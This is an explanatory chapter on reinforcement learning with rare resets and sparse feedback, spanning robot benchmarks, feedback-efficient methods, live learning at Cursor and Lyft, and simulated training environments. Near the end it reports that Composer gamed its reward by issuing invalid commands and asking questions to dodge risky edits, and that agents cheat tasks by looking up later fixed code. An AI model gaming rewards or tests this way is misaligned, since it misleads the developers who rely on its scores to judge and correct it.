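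In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still treated a crash as the end of a navigating robot's attempt, because any collision counts as failure when the robot is in use, but they stopped moving the robot to a new scene after every crash. A robot that could crash once and try again in the same place reached 80% of its goals in an unfamiliar simulated environment, while one that moved on after its first crash reached 74%. Designers can therefore decide separately whether to reset the scene and whether to count rewards after a failure.

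A learner may learn to fail if recovery carries no penalty. Farrahi and Mahmood found this when they turned the Hopper benchmark into a continuing task in which the simulator still stood the robot up after each fall. Diving forward was faster than hopping, so the robot repeatedly dived, fell and was stood back up. They fixed this by subtracting 500 points for each fall and removing a constant reward for staying upright.

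### Asking a person for rare resets

On a table with an open edge, the arm will sometimes need a person to pick up the mug. If the arm can detect that it's stuck, nobody has to watch it constantly. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents an algorithm that learns which states are irreversible, tries to avoid them, and asks for help if it enters one. The helper only has to know how to restore the scene, whereas the mentors in the previous section had to know the right action. In simulated control tasks, the algorithm needed less practice and fewer interventions than earlier methods.

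Zhang and Weihs (2023), in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, call this approach *reset-minimizing* learning. Their method uses a single policy and detects irreversible changes without human labels. In RoboTHOR ObjectNav, a simulated task in which a robot searches rooms for objects, it achieved higher success than ordinary training with 99.97% fewer resets. Navigation is probably a favourable case, because a robot that enters the wrong room can usually leave it.

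Traps are harder to detect when the designer doesn't know what they look like. Sang-Hyun Lee (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, criticises earlier methods for relying on task-specific knowledge to identify irreversible states and for assuming a narrow range of starting states and goals. His algorithm, RSA, detects these states from the agent's behaviour instead of from the states themselves. This could help because a robot arm may make the same useless movements whether a mug is on the floor or wedged behind a box, even though the two states look different. RSA also chooses practice states that are neither too easy nor too hard. Lee reports that it outperformed existing methods with fewer manual resets, in both reversible and irreversible environments.

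### When the arm itself gets stuck

A robot arm can get stuck in an unhelpful position even when it has no object to lose. Farrahi and Mahmood tested this with a simulated two-jointed arm that earned 100 points each time it reached a target. The target then moved, so nobody had to put anything back. The arm learned well when the simulator returned it to its starting pose every 50 steps. Without these resets, it failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs, often standing still or pressing against a joint limit.

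The cause seemed to be the arm's value estimates. In one test, Farrahi and Mahmood gave the arm a fixed random Q-function, and the arm soon stopped reaching targets. When they used a new random Q-function at every step, the arm kept moving around and reached some. A learner whose estimates have settled may therefore repeat the same few movements and stop exploring.

One remedy compares the average reward over the last 100 steps with that over the 100 before. If the average hasn't improved, the learner puts a fixed weight on choosing varied actions until it does. In simulation, this recovered the lost performance, as did layer normalisation, a standard way of normalising the value network. On a real robot arm that had to keep a ball from falling on a screen, the first remedy worked in its single run, but layer normalisation kept triggering emergency stops. These experiments removed only timed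 resets, so simulated robots that fell over still got help.

### CRONOS and large pretrained robot models

The learners in EARL were small neural networks trained from scratch. Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLAs can keep learning when resets are rare.

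CRONOS is a simulated benchmark of 16 tasks in four scenes. Each scene has two objects and two places to put them, giving four instructions of the form "put the object on the receptacle". The robot has 80 steps for each task and then gets its next instruction in the same scene. If it knocks something over, the mess is still there for the next task. Wu and colleagues trained two VLAs, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, with PPO, and then tested them on single tasks from tidy starting positions:

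| Steps between scene resets | Tasks between resets | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 0% | 2% |

Both models almost completely failed with 2,560 steps between resets. EARL's robots went 100,000 steps or more between resets, and some of them learned well, although the amount of movement per step varies by task.

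The arm's starting position caused part of the problem. The demonstrations used to pretrain the VLAs usually started from one fixed pose, but in CRONOS the arm started each task wherever the last one had left it. Moving the arm back to its usual pose between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with 320 steps between resets, and by 10 points with 2,560. A real robot can do this without human help, so Wu and colleagues did so in all their later experiments.

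Success peaked just after each scene reset and then fell as the objects spread out and eventually left the robot's reach. Frequent early resets helped. SpatialVLA reached 40% success when Wu and colleagues reset the scene every 320 steps for the first 600,000 steps and every 2,560 steps after that, compared with 14% when they reset it every 2,560 steps throughout.

Resetting only unrecoverable scenes helped even more. Before each new task, a script checked whether any object had fallen off the table or moved out of reach, and reset the scene if one had. Together with the regular reset every 2,560 steps, this raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%, close to the rate with a reset before every task. The script still did best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets, so its advantage didn't come simply from using more resets. It also worked without the regular resets.

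However, the script reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator. A real robot would have to work out from its cameras that a mug was out of reach, and someone would still have to fetch it.

### Practice in untidy scenes

Resetting the scene less often also had a benefit. Wu and colleagues trained both VLAs for 2.9 million steps, with a scene reset either before every task or after every four tasks, and tested them in two kinds of untidy scene. In one, at least two objects started within 12 centimetres of each other. In the other, the simulator dropped the objects onto the table at random.

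| Model and scene | Reset before every task | Reset after every four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, objects close together | 55.4% | 59.3% |
| OpenVLA, objects dropped at random | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| SpatialVLA, objects close together | 55.2% | 64.3% |
| SpatialVLA, objects dropped at random | 51.2% | 55.0% |

The gains were larger when the robot had to do four tasks in a row. The two kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA scored 40% after training with rarer resets and 26% after training with a reset before every task, while SpatialVLA scored 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, rarer resets had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success and tripled SpatialVLA's. The pattern was similar for sequences of tasks that the models hadn't seen in training.

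These results agree with EARL's finding that untidy practice makes policies more robust. But the test sequences were exactly as long as the gap between resets in training, so the models had trained under the same condition. The comparison also leaves out the 2,560-step gap, where the models had trouble learning at all. Moderately untidy practice therefore seems useful, as long as the robot still succeeds often enough to learn from it.

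### Why learned resets failed in CRONOS

Wu and colleagues also tried two learned substitutes for resets with SpatialVLA. One followed *Leave no Trace* and added the task of putting the object back on a free part of the table. It did no better than regular resets every 2,560 steps. The other followed R3L and sometimes moved the object to another receptacle for variety. With this method, the model failed to learn any of the tasks.

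Wu and colleagues argue that putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, because it is also a pick-and-place task. They add that while the robot is still learning to put objects back, it can push one out of reach, and then it can do neither task.

EARL's results support the first reason. Small policies also failed when the scene was hard to restore, as with the peg and the kitchen. Learned resets did best on tasks like the door, which stays on its hinges however badly the robot handles it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Find Something You Can't Do* that a robot able to restore any scene might already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn.

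The training methods also differed in ways that probably mattered. For the door and the peg, EARL included demonstrations of how to undo the task. Its algorithms also stored old experience, so they could learn from the same success many times, while PPO in CRONOS discarded each batch of experience after an update. Wu and colleagues' version of *Leave no Trace* trains a reset task but omits the early aborts that kept Eysenbach's robots away from places they couldn't leave.

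Pretraining may have made things worse. A new policy hasn't learned to act from any particular starting position, so an unusual one is no less familiar than any other. But a VLA already works best in scenes like those in its demonstrations, so moving objects around for variety can create scenes it handles less well. The benefit of resetting the arm's pose supports this explanation, but CRONOS doesn't separate it from the others. Adding early aborts, a store of past experience and demonstrations of undoing to the same VLA, one at a time, could test them.

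### Training a VLA on a real robot

Fang and colleagues trained a VLA on a real robot without restoring the scene after each attempt. Their system, FIND, lets the robot choose its next task based on how the last attempt left the scene. For example, the robot can practise taking a cube out of a bowl if the cube is already inside, or putting it in if the cube is on the table.

A second model identifies which of eight tasks are possible in the current scene. FIND then picks one at random, favoring those the robot does badly. Each possible task's weight is 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that the robot keeps checking the tasks it does well. If the only two possible tasks have success rates of 90% and 40%, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, and FIND picks the harder one about 86% of the time. After the attempt, the second model compares pictures from before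 and after to judge whether the robot succeeded, so nobody has to score the attempts.

The VLA stays fixed while a small additional network learns to correct the VLA's movements, using demonstrations and stored experience from the robot's own practice. Average success across the eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%.

People still had to restore the scene sometimes. In one typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours and needed 30 interventions, about one every 15 attempts or 12 minutes. Those 15 attempts fall between the four and 32 tasks that separate resets in CRONOS. Other projects have automated this work. Fang and colleagues mention one in which a second robot resets a humanoid and keeps it safe while it learns. Wu and colleagues list earlier robots that relied on scripted movements or purpose-built reset mechanisms.

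FIND doesn't have to learn a general reset, but it relies on preparation. Fang and colleagues listed the tasks beforehand and wrote rules for when each one is possible. They also assume that the VLA can already do each task some of the time. At least one task must be possible in the current scene. If the robot's only mug is on the floor, it cannot practise until somebody picks the mug up.

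## Learning from rare feedback and single attempts

Even a robot that can always practise needs feedback to improve. FIND's robot got feedback on its work every 47 seconds on average. The shop's agent may wait months to find out whether signing a contract was wise, and it can't sign the same contract again to check.

### How little one result can teach

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result therefore carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is easy to predict. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a result carries on average

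$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.08 when $p$ is 1%, because another failure is hardly news.

Toby Ord applies this limit to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One attempt at a long software task can take a million tokens, and its pass-or-fail result gives the model at most one bit. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, each token supplies up to 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 near the end. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits. A score for partial success can also carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a task succeeded may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

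Delay weakens feedback further. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight to 0.37, but the return then includes hundreds of other rewards at nearly full weight, which makes the effect of any one action harder to detect.

Training with resets makes up for rare feedback by repeating the task. If 1% of attempts succeed, a simulator that runs 1,000 attempts will produce about ten successes to learn from. An agent whose only attempt lasts a year will probably see none. Even if it could start again every year, it would need 69 years to have a 50% chance of at least one success.

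Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but Nathan Lambert pointed out in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Interconnects, that this becomes less practical as problems get harder. He suspected that developers were avoiding the difficulty by training agents such as OpenAI's web-research tool Deep Research on the separate tasks within a long job rather than on the result of the whole job.

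The shop's agent gets a profit figure every day, but that figure mixes the effects of many decisions. If sales drop in November, decisions from any of the roughly 240 days since March could be responsible, and the agent can't rerun any of those days to find out.

### Making the first rewards easier to reach

If an agent almost never succeeds, a designer can change the environment it learns in. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) tried this with simple simulated tasks, most of them on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent saw only nearby squares. In one task, the agent earned a reward only after finding lettuce and carrots and combining them into a salad. Without resets, the agent often got stuck in a corner or in an area with no ingredients.

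One change was to make the environment more *dynamic*, meaning that more things happened at random whatever the agent did. In the salad task, ingredients kept growing in new places. The table shows the share of test tasks that agents solved after each kind of training:

| Training environment | No resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0% | 12% |
| Dynamic | 70% | 95% |

Agents that trained in the dynamic version did better even though all the tests used the static version. Co-Reyes and colleagues explain that random changes expose an agent to varied situations before it can reach them by itself, rather like a weak reset. But agents learned less when random events had a probability of 0.5 per step than when the probability was 0.1, because they couldn't plan long sequences of actions. An exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, was not an adequate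 substitute for random changes. An agent with the bonus still struggled to build an axe from parts that other workers carried.

The other change, *environment shaping*, made the task easier at first. In a hunting task, some deer walked towards the agent. Once it had caught those, only deer that ran away were left. This worked better than giving the agent extra rewards for intermediate steps, which can teach it to collect those rewards and neglect the real task.

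The shop's owner could use environment shaping by starting the agent on a few products that sell every day. Random change will help less, because it helps only when it can repair the agent's situation. New lettuce can grow beside an agent stuck in a corner, but a bankrupt shop won't reopen by chance.

### Getting more from one attempt

Other methods leave the environment alone and learn more from each attempt. GRPO can't do this, because it needs several attempts from the same start, but an agent can compare a single attempt with its own forecast. After each step it calculates

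$$\delta = r + \gamma v(s') - v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the estimated value of the old state, $r$ is the reward and $v(s')$ is the estimated value of the new state. Suppose the shop's agent expects to earn £50,000 over the rest of the year. It earns £300 today, but a wave of complaints lowers its forecast to £45,000. Ignoring discounting, δ is 300 + 45,000 − 50,000, or −£4,700. The agent can therefore learn from the complaints months before sales fall.

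Behdin and colleagues suggest learning from such differences in forecast value when rewards arrive too late to trace back to their causes. But an agent needs past experience to make these forecasts. If it has never seen complaints followed by poor sales, it has no reason to lower its forecast when complaints come in, and a shop in its first year has no earlier years to learn from. Behdin and colleagues concede that an agent can learn nothing if no reward ever arrives.

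*Experience replay* stores past attempts so that the agent can train on each one many times. Because the stored actions came from an older policy, the learner usually corrects for the difference with importance sampling, the same reweighting that Elelimy and colleagues use to estimate deviation regret. PPO and similar methods limit the effect of the weights so that one old attempt cannot change the policy too much. Replay gets more learning out of each attempt but adds no new evidence, so an agent that trains on one failed contract a hundred times still has evidence from only that contract.

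Written feedback does add evidence. A failing program often produces an error message that identifies the faulty line, which is far more informative than a score of zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a method called SDPO that turns such messages into a separate signal for every token. The model first attempts the task. It then processes its own attempt again with the feedback added to its input, and calculates how probable each token now seems. The advantage of the token $y_t$ is

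$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. If the feedback lowers the probability of a token from 0.8 to 0.1, its advantage is about −2.1, and training makes it less likely. If the probability doesn't change, the advantage is zero.

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a program that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$. Its program included $n$, and it received feedback that $n$ should be excluded. When the model processed its answer again with this feedback, most token probabilities hardly changed, and the changes were concentrated at the mistake. GRPO would have discouraged every token in the answer equally.

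On a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. SDPO can also start learning before the first success. On problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, Hübotter and colleagues used it to find solutions with about a third as many attempts as simply trying again. Smaller models gained less, probably because a model has to understand the feedback to benefit from it.

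Cursor added a form of written feedback when training its coding agent Composer 2.5 in 2026. It said it did so because credit assignment was getting harder as attempts grew to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### One attempt at each of a hundred scenarios

Hübotter and colleagues usually sampled several attempts at each task and sometimes used a successful one as feedback for the others. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested what a model could learn from only one attempt at each task. Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of complex rules while a second model, acting as a user, tried over several turns to make it break them. The second model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B trained on 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and a program checked whether it had followed the rules.

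The system kept attempts in a replay store and trained a small set of extra weights while the model stayed in use. The table shows average results from nine runs. "New scenarios" means groups that the model had not yet reached, and "all scenarios" means all 100 at the end:

| Method | New scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No training | not reported | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the model's input | 28.3% | 24.1% |
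| REINFORCE++ (uses only the reward) | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO (adds learned value estimates) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 75.2% |

SDPO did best by a wide margin, while giving the model examples from past scenarios did not help. SDPO also received written feedback, so part of its lead may come from that extra information. Its score of 61.2% is a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks than its 75.2% score, which includes scenarios it had already trained on.

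Replay was essential. With REINFORCE++, results improved as Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt for longer, up to 25 updates. At 50 updates, training became unstable because the stored attempts no longer resembled the model's current behaviour. SDPO could use attempts for 50 updates without this problem.

The defender could not repeat a scenario during training, but its mistakes had no lasting consequences. If it broke a rule in scenario 12, scenario 13 still started normally, whereas the shop's agent would have lost a customer for the same mistake. Fallah and colleagues could also rerun every scenario to measure the defender's progress, which the shop's owner can't do.

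### Keeping lessons outside the model

An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by writing down lessons and looking them up later. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and it went through the full set of tasks four times. After each conversation, it wrote a short rule about what to do in that kind of situation.

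In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. If it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In another version, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows average success over the four trials:

| Feedback | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, pass or fail only | 10.3% | not tested |
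| Memory, with corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |

The advantage of corrections over verdicts was largest on hard tasks. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. It solved 22 of those 84 at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts alone. A verdict can rule out one wrong approach, but the model still has to find the right one, which a correction supplies.

These gains came from repeating the same tasks. On its first attempts at later tasks, the agent did no better than one without memory, even though its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier tasks. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The feedback was immediate and always correct, which is rare in a real business. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, though they have released their data.

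Still, the lessons were useful to other agents. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts when it could read rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's success rate rose to 31.4% with Mistral's rules. The shop's agent can't repeat its year, so reading what agents in other shops learned could partly make up for having only one attempt.

*Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) tests whether experience helps with new assignments. It contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. Changes the agent makes to files and records carry over to later levels. If it fails a level, it can't continue, and all the remaining levels count as failures.

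The researchers tested 17 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that manages the model's tools and memory. The models' weights stayed fixed, but their notes carried over from task to task. In the first run, each agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.17% of levels in the first run and 47.67% in the second. Even in the second run, it passed all five levels of only 28 tasks. The median improvement between runs was 5.33 percentage points.

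That improvement combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt, so it isn't a measure of learning. The researchers explain that a fairer test would compare these agents with identical ones whose memory is wiped before each task. Without that comparison, the exam mainly measures how well agents handle long, connected work. The choice of harness clearly matters, however. In the second run, the same six models averaged 28.17% with Hermes-Agent and 16.75% with OpenClaw.

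### The price of never stopping

A neural network that keeps learning can lose old skills because every update changes weights that those skills also depend on. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. If the shop's agent trains on Christmas orders for two months, it may get worse at selling garden furniture. A learner with resets can go back and practise old tasks, but the shop's agent may not see another garden-furniture order until spring.

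Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the defender's best score on each earlier group of scenarios to its final score on that group. The average drop was 4.2 percentage points with SDPO and 8.3 with REINFORCE++. The version with examples in its input dropped by 8.9 points, even though its weights did not change. In the bank tasks, Mistral Large with corrections repeated a success on the next trial 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts alone.

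*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and then discarded the copy so the original never learned Vietnamese.

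At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model got slower. The smallest, with 5 million and 12 million parameters, started to decline after the first cycle, while one with 83 million declined only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before it declined. The models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mix of languages, so a changing environment isn't the only cause.

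The largest model had 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, so predictions for much larger models are uncertain. The shop's agent would not process enough text in a year for this to be a concern, but the result matters more for a system that trains on data from millions of users every day.

An agent that stops learning can also fail when its environment changes. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted. A policy that had stopped learning failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. They regard forgetting and loss of plasticity as weaknesses of current learning methods, and think a changing world still requires learning.

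### Where live learning works

Behdin and colleagues recommend continued learning only in *measurable deployment*, where a system keeps receiving a reward that its designers can trust. A robot vacuum cleaner may have such a reward in the factory, where instruments can score its work, but not in a home, where feedback is sporadic.

Cursor Tab has it in abundance. Its suggestions either match what a developer wants or don't, and the answer comes almost at once. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the developer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the developer rejects it, and 0 if the system suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

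$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The system therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs fresh data from the current model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next update. One cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, whereas the shop's agent makes one decision a day, or 365 a year. After this training, Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but dismissed far fewer.

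Lyft's matching decisions have delayed effects because each trip moves a driver to a place where the next passenger may be easier or harder to find. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft's system estimates what an available driver at each place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. The system values a possible trip as the fare plus the driver's expected earnings at the destination, minus the expected earnings at the starting point.

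Suppose a driver in Oakland can expect to earn $225. A $45 trip to San Francisco, where the driver could expect another $200, is worth 45 + 200 − 225, or $20, ignoring discounting and cancellations. A $50 trip to a quiet suburb, where the driver could expect only $150, is worth −$25. The system therefore ranks the San Francisco trip higher despite its lower fare. Every few seconds, it chooses the set of matches with the highest total value, then uses the results to correct its estimates. Idle drivers provide feedback too, because four seconds without a passenger slightly lowers the estimate for that place.

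Lyft tested the system in 2021 with a month of switchback experiments across its markets. The system reduced the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13%, and cancellations by riders fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so even delayed effects appeared within hours. A poor match might leave a driver in the wrong part of town, but the driver could soon drive elsewhere.

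Live learning was still difficult to introduce. An early version recommended poor matches in many cases because it left out details of how the marketplace worked. Azagirre and colleagues also used a simple formula instead of a neural network to estimate values, so that they could understand a system that changed itself while thousands of people depended on it.

Cursor has also applied live learning to Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version every five hours. The gains were smaller than for Cursor Tab. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

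Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. The training system originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The researchers were able to catch both problems and correct the reward because users kept providing evidence and each bad version lasted only a few hours.

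Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but the researchers expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for longer. They hope each piece of feedback will be more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

The shop's agent could safely use live learning for some of its work. If it tries a new way of answering complaints, customers will respond within days, and a poor answer will usually lose the shop one sale. But a supplier contract might produce one clear result in a year, by which time the shop may have closed.

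## Deciding how much to train in simulation

An agent that signs one supplier contract a year can't learn about contracts from its own results, so it has to know something about them before it starts running the business. It could get that knowledge by practising in a simulation of the business, where nobody loses real money and a bankrupt agent can start again at once. Developers of language-model agents rely heavily on this kind of practice. Their critics think no simulation can be good enough, and that an agent should keep learning from its real work.

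### Buying places to practise

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Suppliers sell *environments*, such as working copies of Airbnb or Excel, and *tasks*, each pairing an instruction with a grader that scores the result. For example, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer.

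A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, and a program can reset it as often as needed. If a $20,000 copy supports 200 tasks that cost $1,000 each, the total is $1,100 per task. The training company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, so in this example computing costs more than building the task and its share of the copy. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

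These prices make sense for a developer, which can spread the cost of a simulated spreadsheet over millions of users, but a shop that makes £100,000 a year can't afford a faithful simulation of its own business.

Money doesn't guarantee quality either. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many people have an AI write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Agents can also cheat, for example by fixing a bug in an old version of a program by looking up the later version that contains the fix. Suppliers often need many rounds of corrections before a high score reliably means that the agent did the work.

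Tasks also have to be hard enough that the agent sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds, because a group of attempts that all get the same score provides no training signal for GRPO. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the agent succeeds about 70% of the time. A trainer can meet these conditions by running a task hundreds of times, which is practical for a spreadsheet task but much less so for a year of trading.

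### How far practice has carried agents

Training in episodes may prepare an agent even for workplaces that weren't simulated. An agent that has practised on enough different software may learn general skills, such as checking its own work or trying another approach when one fails. It can then adapt to a new workplace without changing its weights, because its input affects what it does next. For example, if it has a note that a supplier delivers late, it can order early.

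The evidence on transfer is mixed. A founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. But when Samanta and colleagues trained on olympiad problems, they got their largest gains outside mathematics, and the robots in CRONOS applied some of what they learned to new sequences of tasks.

Results on long tasks are more impressive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with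 checkable answers.

A 50% success rate is more useful when the agent can start again. If attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct answer, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The shop gets only one attempt at each project, so half of its projects would fail.

It also matters whether answers can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

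Some of METR's newer tasks need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capability, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard expected of an employee.

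Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index of capability instead of measuring them. But OpenAI's own report for October 2026 also suggests a wide gap. OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

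Practice in episodes has worked very well where a program can check the answer, but progress on other work is harder to establish. The shop has both kinds of work. A program can check whether the agent added up the invoices correctly, but not whether it chose the right supplier.

### A world too big to learn in advance

The opposing view is usually called the *big world hypothesis*, a name Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave it in 2024. It holds that the world is too complex for any agent to represent fully. If so, no amount of training beforehand can produce a policy that is best in every situation the agent will meet. The agent should instead use its limited capacity on its current situation and update what it knows as that situation changes.

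The hypothesis has clear exceptions. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning can't improve it. They argue that an agent should find the best policy and then stop learning if it has enough memory, computing power and experience to reach that policy. Otherwise, they argue that it should never stop learning, provided it still receives a trustworthy reward.

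A simple estimate shows what an agent can gain by continuing to learn. Suppose the shop's agent estimates daily takings $v$ and corrects the estimate after each day's result $r$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,(r - v)$$

If the step size α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of days so far, the estimate is the average of all past days and gradually settles. If α stays at 0.1, recent days count for more. If takings are £300 a day for 300 days and then fall to £200, the average is still £291 after 30 days at £200, while the fixed-step estimate is £204.

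The drawback of the fixed step is that random variation keeps moving the estimate. If takings vary randomly with a standard deviation of £50, the estimate has a standard deviation of about £11 even when nothing has changed, compared with less than £3 for the average of 330 days. Which method is better depends on how often the world changes. Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment by David Abel and others in an environment that kept switching, where a learner with a fixed step size consistently beat one that settled. They also cite 2007 work by Sutton and others, which found that continued adjustment can help even in an unchanging environment if the agent can't see the whole state.

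Sutton applied the argument to language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He objected that these models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that they have no real goal by which to judge whether an action turned out well. He expected that an agent that learned continually would need no separate training phase. His objection fits a model trained only on text better than one trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, because a grader scores whether the second model's actions worked. But that grader is gone once the model is deployed, so his point about learning from experience then applies to both.

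### Retraining on a schedule

Defenders of train-then-fix can reply that a policy doesn't have to stay frozen for long, because developers collect new data, retrain the model and release it again. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of continual learning. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, so performance falls until somebody notices, and they want the agent to decide when and how to update instead.

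If the world changes gradually, that decision is mostly a matter of cost. Suppose the shop's daily profit falls by another $c$ pounds each day after training, and retraining costs $R$ pounds and restores it completely. Retraining every $n$ days then costs about

$$\frac{cn}{2} + \frac{R}{n}$$

pounds a day, which is lowest when $n = \sqrt{2R/c}$. With $c$ at £1 and $R$ at £800, the owner should retrain every 40 days, at a cost of £40 a day. If retraining cost only £8, the best interval would be four days and the cost £4 a day. Cheap retraining therefore comes close to continuous learning, as with Cursor Tab's two-hour cycle. The formula doesn't cover a sudden change, such as a new tax, because waiting for the next scheduled date could then be very expensive.

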